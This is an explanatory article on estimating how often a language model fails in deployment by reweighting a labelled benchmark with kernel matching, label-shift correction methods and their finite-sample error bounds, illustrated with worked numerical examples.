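# Estimating how often a frontier model fails in real use by reweighting a labelled benchmark: kernel matching methods and their error bounds

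## Why a benchmark's failure rate is not the deployment failure rate

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for deciding which replies count as failures. The model's score is the share of its replies that fail. Developers and regulators usually want to know how often the model will fail in real use, and this rate differs from the benchmark score because benchmark prompts rarely come in the same mix as the prompts people send. Kernel matching methods are one family of statistical methods that correct for this difference using unlabelled real conversations. They reweight the benchmark until its average features match those of the real conversations, then use the weights to estimate the failure rate in deployment.

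A made-up example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of three kinds of request: jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get a model to break its rules), tasks that need a tool such as a calculator or web search, and ordinary questions.

| Kind of request | Failure rate | Share of benchmark | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 20% | one third | 1% |
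| Tool tasks | 2% | one third | 19% |
| Ordinary questions | 0.5% | one third | 80% |

The benchmark's failure rate is the plain average of the three rates, 7.5%. The deployment failure rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.19 × 2% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 0.98%. The model and the grading rule are the same in both calculations, and so is the failure rate for each kind of request. Only the mix differs, and that alone makes the benchmark overstate the deployment rate more than sevenfold. (A benchmark made entirely of ordinary questions would err the other way and report 0.5%, about half the true figure.)

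Benchmark designers usually have good reasons to overrepresent prompts that are more likely to cause failures. At the rates above, an evaluator has to read about 200 ordinary conversations to find one failure, but only five jailbreak attempts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes current pre-release evaluations as mostly synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts, and production prompts that developers picked because they were difficult, severe or adversarial. These prompts are useful for stress-testing a model, but they give a poor estimate of how often it misbehaves in real use.

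A bigger benchmark doesn't help either. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, separates the requirement that a test be large enough from the requirement that its inputs represent deployment. A few hundred prompts can meet the first requirement, since a model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent prompts without a failure. But that 1% is the failure rate on prompts like the ones in the test. Running 299,000 of them would give a more precise estimate of that rate, not of the deployment failure rate.

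### Source, target and grading rule

The correction methods come from a field called domain adaptation. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) defines a domain as a probability distribution over pairs of features and labels. The source, with distribution P, is the domain with labelled data, here the benchmark. The target, with distribution Q, is the domain of interest, here the deployment conversations, for which only unlabelled data are available. Below, x stands for the features of an item (a prompt or a whole transcript) and y for its label.

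The failure rate is the share of deployment interactions in which the model does what a fixed grading rule counts as a failure. Williams and colleagues freeze a grader prompt for each type of misbehaviour and use it both before and after release. They note that the rates they report are outputs of those graders, which may be imperfect. If a grader misses half of a model's lies, even a perfect reweighting method will give half the true rate of lying. A stricter grader changes what is being estimated, so two failure rates are comparable only if the same rule produced them.

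Unlabelled target data can't determine the failure rate without an assumption about how P and Q are related. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, call the problem "underspecified" without one, since several assumptions can fit the same observations and lead to different corrections. Kouw and Loog conclude that every adaptation method fails in some setting. The literature mostly uses two assumptions.

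### Label shift and covariate shift

Label shift is the assumption that only the class proportions change. Within each class, the features keep the same distribution:

P(x | y) = Q(x | y) for every class y, while P(y) and Q(y) may differ.

Much of the literature calls label shift "prior probability shift". Garg and colleagues give a medical example. Diseases cause symptoms, so a pandemic raises the number of sick people without changing the disease's symptoms. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2026) gives the example of a case-control study, in which researchers decide in advance how many infected and how many healthy people to include.

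Suppose a company grades a month of chat logs from its language model and keeps 1,000 failures and 1,000 successes, picked at random, as a benchmark. The benchmark's failure rate is 50% because the company chose equal numbers of each. The next month brings a million new transcripts, of which 1% are failures. Label shift holds if the new failures read like last month's failures and the new successes read like last month's successes.

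Covariate shift is the assumption that the mix of inputs changes while the chance of each label, given the input, stays the same:

P(y | x) = Q(y | x), while P(x) and Q(x) may differ.

A benchmark may be full of jailbreak attempts that real users rarely send, but a particular jailbreak prompt makes the model fail with the same probability whether a tester or a customer typed it. This is close to true by construction when the model, its sampling settings and the grader are held fixed and x is the complete input, because the model's reply then depends only on x and chance. The deployment failure rate is then the average of P(failure | x) over the target inputs (Tasche, 2022, *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*). The 0.98% above is this average.

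Covariate shift and label shift are almost incompatible. Under covariate shift, the chance r(x) of failure given input x is the same in benchmark and deployment. By Bayes' rule, input x then makes up a share r(x)P(x)/P(failure) of the benchmark's failures and r(x)Q(x)/Q(failure) of the deployment's. Under label shift, these shares are equal, so Q(x)/P(x) must equal Q(failure)/P(failure) for every input that ever fails. By the same reasoning, it must equal Q(success)/P(success) for every input that ever succeeds. If any input sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds, both conditions apply to it, so the two ratios must be equal. Since the probabilities of failure and success add up to one in each distribution, both ratios must be 1. Then Q(x) = P(x) everywhere, which means there is no shift.

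In the three-request example, the model can succeed or fail on every kind of request, so covariate shift holds but label shift on failures does not. The violation is large, with jailbreak attempts accounting for 89% of failures in the benchmark and 20% in deployment.

The exception is when the input determines the outcome. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives an example in which two classes occupy separate stretches of a line. Changing the class proportions changes neither the distribution of inputs within each class nor the probability of each class given an input, so both assumptions hold. The paper illustrates the ordinary case with positive and negative reviews of electronics and books. If the number of reviews in one product category changes, the features shift within both the positive and negative classes, but the probability that a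 given text is positive stays the same. Changing the mix of riskier and safer requests has the same effect.

When the developer swaps in a new model or tightens the grading rule, P(y | x) itself changes, which Damke and Hüllermeier call concept shift. Reweighting the old grades can't recover the new failure rate, so the developer has to run and grade the benchmark again.

Label shift survives a coarser description of the data, but covariate shift may not. If the distribution of whole transcripts within each class stays the same, so does the distribution of any features computed from them, such as a summary vector or a detector's verdict. To see how covariate shift can fail, suppose an evaluator records only whether a request was an ordinary question or "something else", which combines jailbreak attempts with tool tasks. In the benchmark, "something else" fails 11% of the time. In deployment,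 where tool tasks outnumber jailbreak attempts nineteen to one, it fails 2.9% of the time. The chance of failure given the recorded feature has changed, although the chance given the full input has not, so the evaluator's estimate is 0.20 × 11% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 2.6% instead of 0.98%. Tasche proves more generally that a coarser description preserves covariate shift for every target that stays within the range of source inputs only if it contains as much information about the label as the full description.

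### Two uses of the word "class"

Everything about label shift depends on what the classes are, and with language models the word has two natural uses.

In one use, the class is the outcome, failure or success, so the class proportions in the target, α*, include the failure rate. This use needs features of the transcript, including the model's reply, rather than of the prompt alone. A fixed model has a fixed chance of failure on each prompt, so by the argument above, label shift on prompts would mean that the mix of prompts hadn't changed, unless every prompt's outcome were certain. With complete transcripts and a grader that always gives the same verdict on the same transcript, x determines y, and label shift becomes possible. Label shift still doesn't hold if, for example, the benchmark's failing transcripts are nearly all jailbreaks and the deployment's are mostly botched calculations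 and wrong answers.

In the other use, the class is the kind of request. Each kind i has a share α_i of the target and a failure rate r_i, which the evaluator measures on the benchmark, and

deployment failure rate = Σ α_i r_i.

Prompts are enough here because a prompt shows what someone is asking for. Label shift now means that within each kind of request, such as tool tasks, the benchmark and deployment have the same distribution. This assumption lets a method estimate the α_i from unlabelled prompts. It also justifies applying the benchmark failure rates r_i to deployment, since a kind of request will generally have a different failure rate if the mix of requests within it changes. The "something else" category above is an example where r_i does not carry over.

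*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) does this multiplication with real data. It takes refusal rates from the AIR 2024 safety benchmark, counts every non-refusal as a failure, and multiplies each category's failure rate by that category's share of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are useful only as an illustration. Claude 3 Haiku had similar refusal rates on the benchmark's prompts about sexual content (80.6%) and about violence and extremism (84.8%). But sexual content made up 5.93% of WildChat and violence 0.79%, so the estimated failures are 1.15% of all queries for sexual content and 0.12% for violence. Adding the two remaining categories, self-harm and hate speech, gives a total of about 1.3% of queries if the categories don't overlap, whereas the plain average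 of the four benchmark failure rates is 10.4%. The paper warns that WildChat is itself a biased sample and doesn't present the results as precise estimates. The calculation also assumes that a violent prompt in AIR 2024 resembles a violent prompt from a real user. This is the label shift assumption again, and the fact that many safety prompts read like tests gives reason to doubt it.

Which use is open to a developer depends on whether the model has been released. Before release, the developer has no transcripts of the new model with real users, but does have traffic from the previous model. Williams and colleagues sample user turns from recent conversations in such traffic and keep everything up to and including the user's message. This data can supply the proportions of the different kinds of request if we also assume that people will ask the new model roughly what they asked the old one.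 After release, the developer has the new model's own transcripts and can use the outcome as the class.

### Kernels, mean embeddings and maximum mean discrepancy

Matching a benchmark to deployment data requires a measure of how far apart two collections of text are. This measure starts from a feature map Φ, a function that turns a prompt or transcript into a vector. The vector can have just one coordinate. For example, Φ(x) can be 1 if a detector flags transcript x as suspicious and 0 otherwise. If the detector flags 90% of the failures and 5% of the successes in the company's benchmark, the average features of the two classes are 0.90 and 0.05. Φ may also have infinitely many coordinates.

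Kernels make the infinite case workable. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that returns the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′), and so acts as a similarity score between two items. The survey *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) gives a small example. For vectors of two numbers, squaring the ordinary inner product gives the same result as first mapping each vector (x₁, x₂) to (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂) and then taking the inner product. A program that needs only inner products can compute the square and skip the map. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

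k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²),

whose feature map is infinite-dimensional. For text, x here is already a list of numbers, typically one that a language model computes to represent the passage. The bandwidth σ sets the scale of similarity: two items at distance σ score 0.61, and two items at distance 3σ score 0.01.

The kernel mean embedding of a distribution is its average feature vector, Φ(P) = E[Φ(X)] for X drawn from P. In practice one averages over a sample of n items, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the distance between two such averages, ‖Φ(P) − Φ(Q)‖. It needs nothing but the kernel, since, as *A Kernel Approach to Multivariate Generalized Gammas Convolutions* (2026) writes it,

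MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where X and X′ are independent draws from one distribution and Y and Y′ from the other.

We can compute the MMD by hand for the three-request example. Let Φ(x) be (1, 0, 0) for a jailbreak attempt, (0, 1, 0) for a tool task and (0, 0, 1) for an ordinary question, so k is 1 for two requests of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The benchmark's mean embedding is (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) and the deployment's is (0.01, 0.19, 0.80). Two random benchmark requests are of the same kind with probability 0.333, two random deployment requests with probability 0.676, and one of each with probability 0.333. So MMD² = 0.333 + 0.676 − 2 × 0.333 = 0.343, and the MMD is 0.59.

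With a crude feature map, the MMD can be 0 even when two distributions differ. Suppose every item in P sits at 0 on a line, while half the items in Q sit at −1 and half at +1. If Φ(x) is just x, both averages are 0 and so is the MMD. The Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives MMD² = 1 + 0.568 − 1.213 = 0.355. The Gaussian kernel is "characteristic", which means that different distributions always have different mean embeddings. This guarantee applies only to the vectors that go into the kernel, so if converting the text to vectors removes the detail that makes a prompt dangerous, no kernel can recover it.

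*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), a paper on fairness criteria, gives a second way to write the MMD, which connects matching mean embeddings to failure rates. Each kernel comes with a space of functions, and the MMD is the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, among functions in that space of size at most 1. The chance of failure r(x) is also a function of the input. If it belongs to the space and covariate shift holds, the gap between the benchmark's failure rate and the deployment's is at most the size of r times the MMD. In the example, r has size √(0.20² + 0.02² + 0.005²) = 0.201, so the gap is at most 0.201 × 0.59, or about 11.8 percentage points. The actual gap is 6.5 points. If some reweighting of the benchmark brought the MMD to zero, the gap would also be zero.

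With the same vectors, the estimated failure rate depends on which kind of shift the analyst assumes. Suppose an analyst has the benchmark's labels and the deployment mix of (0.01, 0.19, 0.80), and assumes label shift with failure and success as the classes. The benchmark's failures average (0.89, 0.09, 0.02) and its successes average (0.29, 0.35, 0.36). Jailbreak attempts make up a smaller share of deployment than of the benchmark's successes, so the blend of the two averages closest to the deployment mix contains no failures, and the analyst reports a failure rate of 0%. An analyst who assumed covariate shift would report 0.98% from the same data.

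Researchers have taken three approaches to estimating a deployment failure rate. The first matches the benchmark's class proportions to those in deployment by finding the mix of class averages closest to the deployment average. Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023) call this distribution feature matching in *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching*. The second, kernel mean matching, gives each benchmark item its own weight and assumes covariate shift. Williams and colleagues take the third approach, which is to sample deployment traffic directly instead of using a benchmark, if necessary by having the new model answer old conversations.

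## The case for matching class proportions

If label shift holds, the deployment data are a mixture of classes that the evaluator already has examples of. With c classes,

Q = α*₁P₁ + α*₂P₂ + … + α*_cP_c,

where P_i is the distribution of class i in the benchmark and α*_i is that class's share of deployment. The labelled benchmark items show what each P_i looks like, and the unlabelled deployment data show what Q looks like. Only the shares are unknown, and because they add up to one, there are c − 1 of them to find. When the classes are failure and success, that leaves one unknown number, the failure rate.

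The main argument for distribution feature matching (DFM) is that it only has to estimate one number, the overall failure rate. A company with 1,000 labelled failures, 1,000 labelled successes and a million new transcripts has a lot of data for that, whereas a method that gives each benchmark item its own weight has to choose 2,000 numbers using the same data. The company also doesn't need to work out which of the new transcripts are failures. A detector can misjudge tens of thousands of them and still lead to the right failure rate, as long as the company knows how often the detector makes each kind of mistake.

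### Finding the closest mix

Taking averages preserves mixtures. If 1% of transcripts are failures, the average feature vector of all transcripts is 1% of the failures' average plus 99% of the successes' average. With finite samples this holds only approximately, so Dussap and colleagues choose the proportions that come closest:

α̂ = the α that minimises ‖α₁Φ(P̂₁) + … + α_cΦ(P̂_c) − Φ(Q̂)‖², subject to every α_i ≥ 0 and Σ α_i = 1.

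The hats on P̂ and Q̂ mark averages over the available samples. The two conditions restrict α to the simplex, which is a line segment for two classes and a triangle for three.

Φ may have infinitely many coordinates, but the minimisation involves only c variables. Expanding the square and dropping the part that doesn't depend on α leaves

minimise ½αᵀĜα − qᵀα, with Ĝ_ij = ⟨Φ(P̂_i), Φ(P̂_j)⟩ and q_i = ⟨Φ(P̂_i), Φ(Q̂)⟩,

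under the same two conditions. (The paper prints a plus sign before qᵀα, but expanding the square gives a minus.) This is a quadratic program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly when c is small. Every entry of Ĝ and q is an average of kernel values.

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a kernel. Dussap and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel and pick the bandwidth σ that best separates the class averages, which requires only the labelled data.
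2. For each pair of classes, average the kernel over all pairs of benchmark items with one item from each class. These averages fill the c-by-c matrix Ĝ.
3. For each class, average the kernel over all pairs of one benchmark item from that class and one deployment item. These averages fill q.
4. Solve the quadratic program for α̂.
5. Convert α̂ into a failure rate.

These steps don't use the benchmark's own class proportions. The company chose a benchmark in which half the examples are failures, but the calculation would estimate the same quantity if it had chosen a tenth. Dussap and colleagues give a variant in which the estimated proportions can add up to less than one, to allow for deployment data from a class that the benchmark lacks.

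### Two classes, worked by hand

With two classes, no software is necessary. Write Φ_F and Φ_S for the average features of the benchmark's failures and successes, Φ_Q for the deployment average, and α for the failure rate. The squared distance to minimise is

‖α(Φ_F − Φ_S) − (Φ_Q − Φ_S)‖².

Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α̂ = ⟨Φ_Q − Φ_S, Φ_F − Φ_S⟩ / ‖Φ_F − Φ_S‖².

Geometrically, the formula projects the deployment average onto the line through the two class averages. The estimate is the projection's position on that line, with the successes' average at 0 and the failures' average at 1. If the projection falls outside this range, DFM returns the nearer endpoint. The denominator is the squared MMD between failures and successes, so the formula is undefined if the two classes have the same average features.

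In the company's case, Φ has one coordinate, the detector's verdict, which averages 0.90 for failures and 0.05 for successes. The million new transcripts contain 10,000 failures, of which the detector flags 9,000, and 990,000 successes, of which it flags 49,500. The company sees only the total, 58,500 flags, or 5.85%. The formula then gives

α̂ = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 1%.

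Simply counting flags would have given a failure rate of 5.85%, almost six times too high, because 85% of the flagged transcripts are successes. The correction removes these false alarms from the total without identifying them individually.

### An older correction with several names

This arithmetic is much older than kernel methods. Epidemiologists use it to estimate the share of people who have a disease from the share who test positive, and they usually call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. George Forman introduced it to machine learning in the 2000s as adjusted counting. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) derived a version for any number of classes and named it black-box shift estimation. Epidemiologists had published a forerunner of that version in 1966.

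The general version starts with a classifier that assigns each item to one of the c classes. Its confusion matrix M records its mistakes on the benchmark: M_ij is the share of class j items that it assigns to class i. Let Y be the list of shares that it assigns to each class in deployment. Under label shift, Y = Mα, so α̂ = M⁻¹Y. For the company,

- M has rows (0.90, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.95);
- Y is (0.0585, 0.9415);
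- M⁻¹Y is (0.01, 0.99).

The classifier may be biased or inaccurate, because the method requires only that M has an inverse. This rules out classifiers that respond to one class exactly as they would to some mix of the others.

Dussap and colleagues prove that black-box shift estimation is DFM with a particular feature map and without the condition that proportions can't be negative. The feature map Φ(x) is a list of c numbers, with a 1 for the class that the classifier picks and 0s elsewhere. In their experiments, the matrix inverse often returned negative proportions when some classes were small, and restoring the condition gave slightly better results.

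### What a kernel adds

A detector reduces a long transcript to a yes or a no, but DFM can use any number of features at once. Suppose the company also records whether the user complains in the next message, which happens after 40% of failures and 2% of successes in the benchmark. Then Φ_F − Φ_S = (0.85, 0.38). If complaints follow 2.38% of deployment transcripts, the complaint rate also implies a failure rate of 1%, and the projection formula returns 1%.

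If complaints instead follow 3.18% of deployment transcripts, complaints alone would imply a failure rate of (0.0318 − 0.02) / 0.38 = 3.1%, while the detector still implies 1%. DFM gives 1.35%, an average of the two estimates weighted in proportion to the square of each feature's gap between the classes: 0.85² = 0.72 for the detector and 0.38² = 0.14 for complaints. The disagreement between the estimates is also useful, because it means either that chance has distorted one of the feature averages or that more than the class proportions has changed.

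A Gaussian kernel does the same with infinitely many features. This matters most when there are more than two classes. A single yes-or-no detector can't recover the shares of three kinds of request, because the share it flags is one number and there are two unknowns. Matching with a characteristic kernel can recover the proportions as long as no class's distribution is a combination of the others', a condition that every method needs.

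But using more features doesn't guarantee a better estimate. The weights in the example depend on the gap between the classes but not on how noisy each feature is. They also depend on units, so doubling a feature's scale quadruples its weight. A poorly chosen kernel can therefore do worse than a good detector.

### Experiments on kernel matching

Iyer, Nath and Sarawagi (2014), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Class Ratio Estimation*, gave the first theoretical analysis of the kernel version of this estimator. They credit the basic formulation to a 2013 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who had adapted it from kernel mean matching, which weights each item separately. Dussap and colleagues use the name "kernel mean matching" for the class-proportion version too. Iyer and colleagues also added a way to learn the kernel by combining Gaussian kernels of different widths, favouring combinations that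 keep the class averages far apart and recover the correct proportions on resampled training data where those proportions are known.

Their main experiments used six two-class datasets. Five were small standard datasets, from which they drew 200 training items per class and test sets of 100. The sixth came from 6.4 million YouTube comments labelled as spam or not, with 250 training items per class and test sets of 1,000. They varied the share of one class in the test set from 1% to 99% and averaged the errors over ten random draws. The baseline was to train a classifier and count how many test items it assigned to each class.

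The baseline's error was often lowest when the test set was split about evenly between the two classes, like the training data, and rose as the split became less even. The error of kernel matching changed much less. Kernel matching also beat an earlier method that matches distributions using a different measure of distance, on every dataset except YouTube. Learning the kernel usually reduced the error further, by up to a third on YouTube. In another test, on recordings of military vehicles with three classes and 90 training items per class, kernel matching with a learned kernel reduced the average error per class from 0.12 to 0.05.

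These results are good evidence that counting a classifier's predictions estimates class proportions poorly after a shift, but they are much weaker evidence about rare failures. In a test set of 100 items, a class with a 1% share has one member. An error of 0.05, or five percentage points, is five times the failure rate the company wants to measure.

Lipton and colleagues, however, found that black-box shift estimation improved faster with more data than the kernel method of Zhang and colleagues on images of handwritten digits. They attribute this to the classifier learning which features matter, whereas the kernel method uses features determined by a kernel chosen in advance. An evaluator of language models could narrow this difference by applying the kernel to a language model's numerical representation of each transcript, but neither set of experiments tried this.

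### The maximum-likelihood rival

*Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025), a follow-up to the work on DFM, describes maximum likelihood as "probably the most common approach" to label shift. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker introduced the method in 2002. It finds the class proportions that make the deployment data most probable, whereas DFM matches averages. It needs a classifier that gives each transcript a probability of failure. It starts from a guess at the failure rate, adjusts every transcript's probability to fit that guess, uses the average of the adjusted probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the guesses settle. If the company starts at 50% and uses only its yes-or-no detector, the first pass gives 14.5%, the second gives 6.1%, and later passes converge on 1%, the same answer as DFM. The methods differ once the classifier gives finer scores. Maximum likelihood then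 depends on the classifier being calibrated, which means that 30% of the benchmark transcripts it gives a 30% chance of failure should actually be failures.

Calibration explains why early evaluations of maximum likelihood conflict. Iyer and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it did no better than counting a classifier's predictions. Garg and colleagues found that with calibrated classifiers, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than that of black-box shift estimation, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage disappeared when they replaced the classifier's scores with only its predicted classes. They concluded that black-box shift estimation loses accuracy because it discards information, and that the choice between matching and likelihood matters little. Maximum likelihood also did better in a test where one class made up 1% of the target, as in the company's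 case, but that test used synthetic data and a classifier with access to the true probabilities.

More recent comparisons also favour methods that keep the detailed scores. Moreo, González and del Coz (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, ranked six methods on 42 datasets of text, tables and images. Black-box shift estimation had an average rank of 4.1, and maximum likelihood had 2.5. The best two methods, at 2.2 and 1.9, use kernels to estimate how a classifier's scores are distributed within each class, then apply maximum likelihood. The comparison did not include kernel matching of averages. Wen, Betken and Hang (2023), in *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation*, argue against matching features because the unknowns concern only the labels. They match class probabilities instead, and report that this beats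 both feature matching and maximum likelihood on real datasets, especially when there are many classes.

So the case for estimating class proportions is stronger than the case for using kernel averages to do so. All of these methods rely on label shift and have the same small number of unknowns. DFM adds a single analysis that covers many choices of features, with guarantees for finite samples and for some departures from label shift.

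### Computing with millions of transcripts

A standing objection to kernel methods is that they need a lot of computation. Lipton and colleagues could not run the kernel method of Zhang and colleagues on more than about 8,000 items, because it builds and inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every item. The quadratic program in DFM avoids that inversion, but steps 2 and 3 still compare every benchmark item with every other item, so the company would need to compute about two billion kernel values.

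Dussap and colleagues reduce this cost with random Fourier features, which replace the infinite feature map with a finite one that gives nearly the same inner products. The idea relies on a way of rewriting the Gaussian kernel as an average of cosines:

k(x, x′) = E[cos(ω·(x − x′))],

where ω is a random vector drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ in each coordinate.

To build the features, the program draws D/2 random vectors ω once and uses them for every item. For each item x, it records cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) for each ω and multiplies all D numbers by √(2/D). Because cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), the inner product of the lists for x and x′ is the average of cos(ω·(x − x′)) over the vectors drawn. A larger D brings this average closer to the true kernel value.

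Each item now needs only one pass, so the amount of computation grows with D(n + m) instead of n(n + m), where n and m are the numbers of benchmark and deployment items. Dussap and colleagues solved the problem in under a second on a laptop graphics processor, using two datasets of five million points in dimension 5. The exact kernel took almost two minutes. Representations of text usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a company shouldn't expect the same speed.

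The saving also depends on the size of the benchmark. With 2,000 labelled items and D = 1,000, the company would only halve its work. But it could also compute each class average once and store it as a list of 1,000 numbers. When next month's transcripts arrive, the company would only have to average their features and solve the quadratic program again.

### From class proportions to a failure rate

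If the classes are failure and success, step 5 needs no calculation because α̂ already contains the failure rate. If the classes are kinds of request, the evaluator puts the estimated shares into the sum Σ α_i r_i.

The three kinds of request from the earlier example show what the correction achieves here. Suppose a classifier sorts prompts with these error rates, measured on the benchmark:

| True kind of request | Sorted as jailbreak | Sorted as tool task | Sorted as ordinary |
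|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempt | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Tool task | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| Ordinary question | 1% | 4% | 95% |

In deployment, the true shares are 1% jailbreak attempts, 19% tool tasks and 80% ordinary questions, but this classifier assigns 2.08%, 20.35% and 77.57% of prompts to those classes, respectively. The share of jailbreak attempts roughly doubles, mostly because the classifier mistakes a few in every hundred ordinary questions and tool tasks for them. Multiplying the raw shares by the failure rates of 20%, 2% and 0.5% gives an estimated overall failure rate of 1.21%. Solving Y = Mα first recovers the true shares, which give a failure rate of 0.98%.

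Using kinds of request as the classes makes the estimated failure rate less sensitive to errors in the class proportions. If the estimate wrongly moves one percentage point of traffic from ordinary questions to jailbreak attempts, the estimated failure rate rises by 0.01 × (20% − 0.5%), or about 0.2 percentage points. When failure is itself a class, a one-point error in its share is a one-point error in the estimated failure rate. However, using kinds of request requires each kind's failure rate, r_i, to be the same in deployment as on the benchmark.

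An evaluator with complete transcripts can also combine the two uses, which helps when the benchmark and deployment have different mixes of failures. Splitting the outcomes by kind of request gives six classes, such as "failed jailbreak attempt" and "successful tool task", where "failed" still means that the model failed under the grading rule. In the example, the three failing classes make up 0.20%, 0.38% and 0.40% of deployment, for a total of 0.98%. However, the evaluator then needs labelled examples of all six classes and features that can pick out classes with shares well below 1%.

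### Use on language models so far

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a frontier model's failure rate estimated by matching class proportions with a kernel. Williams and colleagues resampled real conversations to get the failure rates they report for OpenAI's models. There are also few precedents in related fields. Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, used class-proportion estimation to study how 16,828 Reddit users changed their behaviour after a wave of bans, and wrote that the literature had not yet discussed any application of the method to monitoring online content.

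The two-class correction has become popular with people who use one language model to grade another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes measuring the grading model's error rates on a sample that humans have also graded, then using them to correct its raw score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula that gave the company its 1% figure. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) reverses the equation to turn a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate. To check that no more than 1% of transcripts fail, the company would test whether the detector flags more than 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.01 = 5.85% of them.

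*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a developer could in principle measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for later models, if those rates stay the same. This condition is label shift applied to the grader's verdicts. It would fail if, for example, a new model's mistakes were subtler and the grader missed more of them.

Attempts to apply the correction have had problems when the grader was weak or there were few labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies agents that carry out transactions for customers. Its grading model caught only about 20% of the known failure patterns. If a grader that catches 20% of failed turns flags 10% of all turns, the true failure rate is 50% if it never flags a good turn, and 33% if it wrongly flags 5% of good turns. The paper treats its corrected figures as orders of magnitude only, partly because it measured the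 20% on failure patterns rather than individual turns.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies the correction to language models that sometimes recommend products missing from the shop's catalogue. For Amazon's catalogue, the corrected hallucination rates ranged from 44.4% to 65.4%. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the paper estimated one of the grader's two error rates from only three labelled recommendations outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected hallucination rates were negative. DFM would have returned 0% in those cases, which is a possible rate but no better supported by the data.

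## How large the guaranteed error is, and what it means for rare failures

The company's formula returned exactly 1% because the example used the detector's true error rates. A real company would have to estimate those rates from its 1,000 failures and 1,000 successes, and chance would distort the estimates. Theorem 1 of Dussap and colleagues limits how far such sampling errors can move the estimated class proportions from the true ones. It applies to samples of any size and requires two things besides label shift:

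- The features are bounded, so there is a constant C with ‖Φ(x)‖ ≤ C for every item. The detector's verdict and the Gaussian kernel both satisfy this with C = 1.
- The class averages are linearly independent, so none of them is a combination of the others.

Let n_i be the number of benchmark items in class i, c the number of classes and m the number of deployment items. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

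‖α̂ − α*‖ ≤ (2CR / √Δmin) · (1/√(min n_i) + 1/√m), where R = 2 + √(2 log(2c/δ)).

Δmin measures how well separated the classes are. It is the second smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the class averages, once their mean has been subtracted from each.

### Why the bound holds

The proof compares two blends of the benchmark's class averages. One uses the estimated proportions, Σα̂_iΦ(P̂_i), and the other uses the true proportions, Σα*_iΦ(P̂_i).

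1. If the blends are close together, the proportions must be close too. The squared distance between the blends is (α̂ − α*)ᵀĜ(α̂ − α*), where Ĝ is the matrix of inner products from the quadratic program. Both sets of proportions add up to one, so the entries of α̂ − α* add up to zero. Δmin is the smallest value of uᵀĜu over vectors u of length 1 whose entries add up to zero. The distance between the blends is therefore at least √Δmin · ‖α̂ − α*‖. (This is strong convexity: the function that DFM minimises curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every allowed direction.)
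2. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the blends is at most the distance from the estimated blend to the deployment average Φ(Q̂), plus the distance from Φ(Q̂) to the true-proportions blend. DFM chose α̂ to make the first distance as small as possible, so it can't exceed the second. The total is at most twice the second distance.
3. Under label shift, blending the exact class averages in the true proportions gives exactly Φ(Q). The true-proportions blend therefore misses Φ(Q̂) only because of sampling error, by at most Σα*_i‖Φ(P̂_i) − Φ(P_i)‖ + ‖Φ(Q̂) − Φ(Q)‖. No other step uses label shift.
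4. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for vectors limits each of these sampling errors. The average of N independent vectors of length at most C lies within C(2 + √(2 log(1/ε)))/√N of its expected value with probability at least 1 − ε. Independent errors partly cancel, which keeps the expected distance below 2C/√N. The logarithm allows for unlucky samples: replacing one item moves the average by at most 2C/N, and McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on functions of independent data, turns that limit into a probability. Taking ε = δ/2c for each class and ε = δ/2 for the deployment data keeps the total chance of exceeding any of the limits below δ.

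Together the steps give

‖α̂ − α*‖ ≤ (2CR / √Δmin) · (Σ α*_i/√n_i + 1/√m).

This is sharper than the theorem stated above. The sum is a weighted average of the values 1/√n_i, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and replacing the sum with that largest value gives the theorem.

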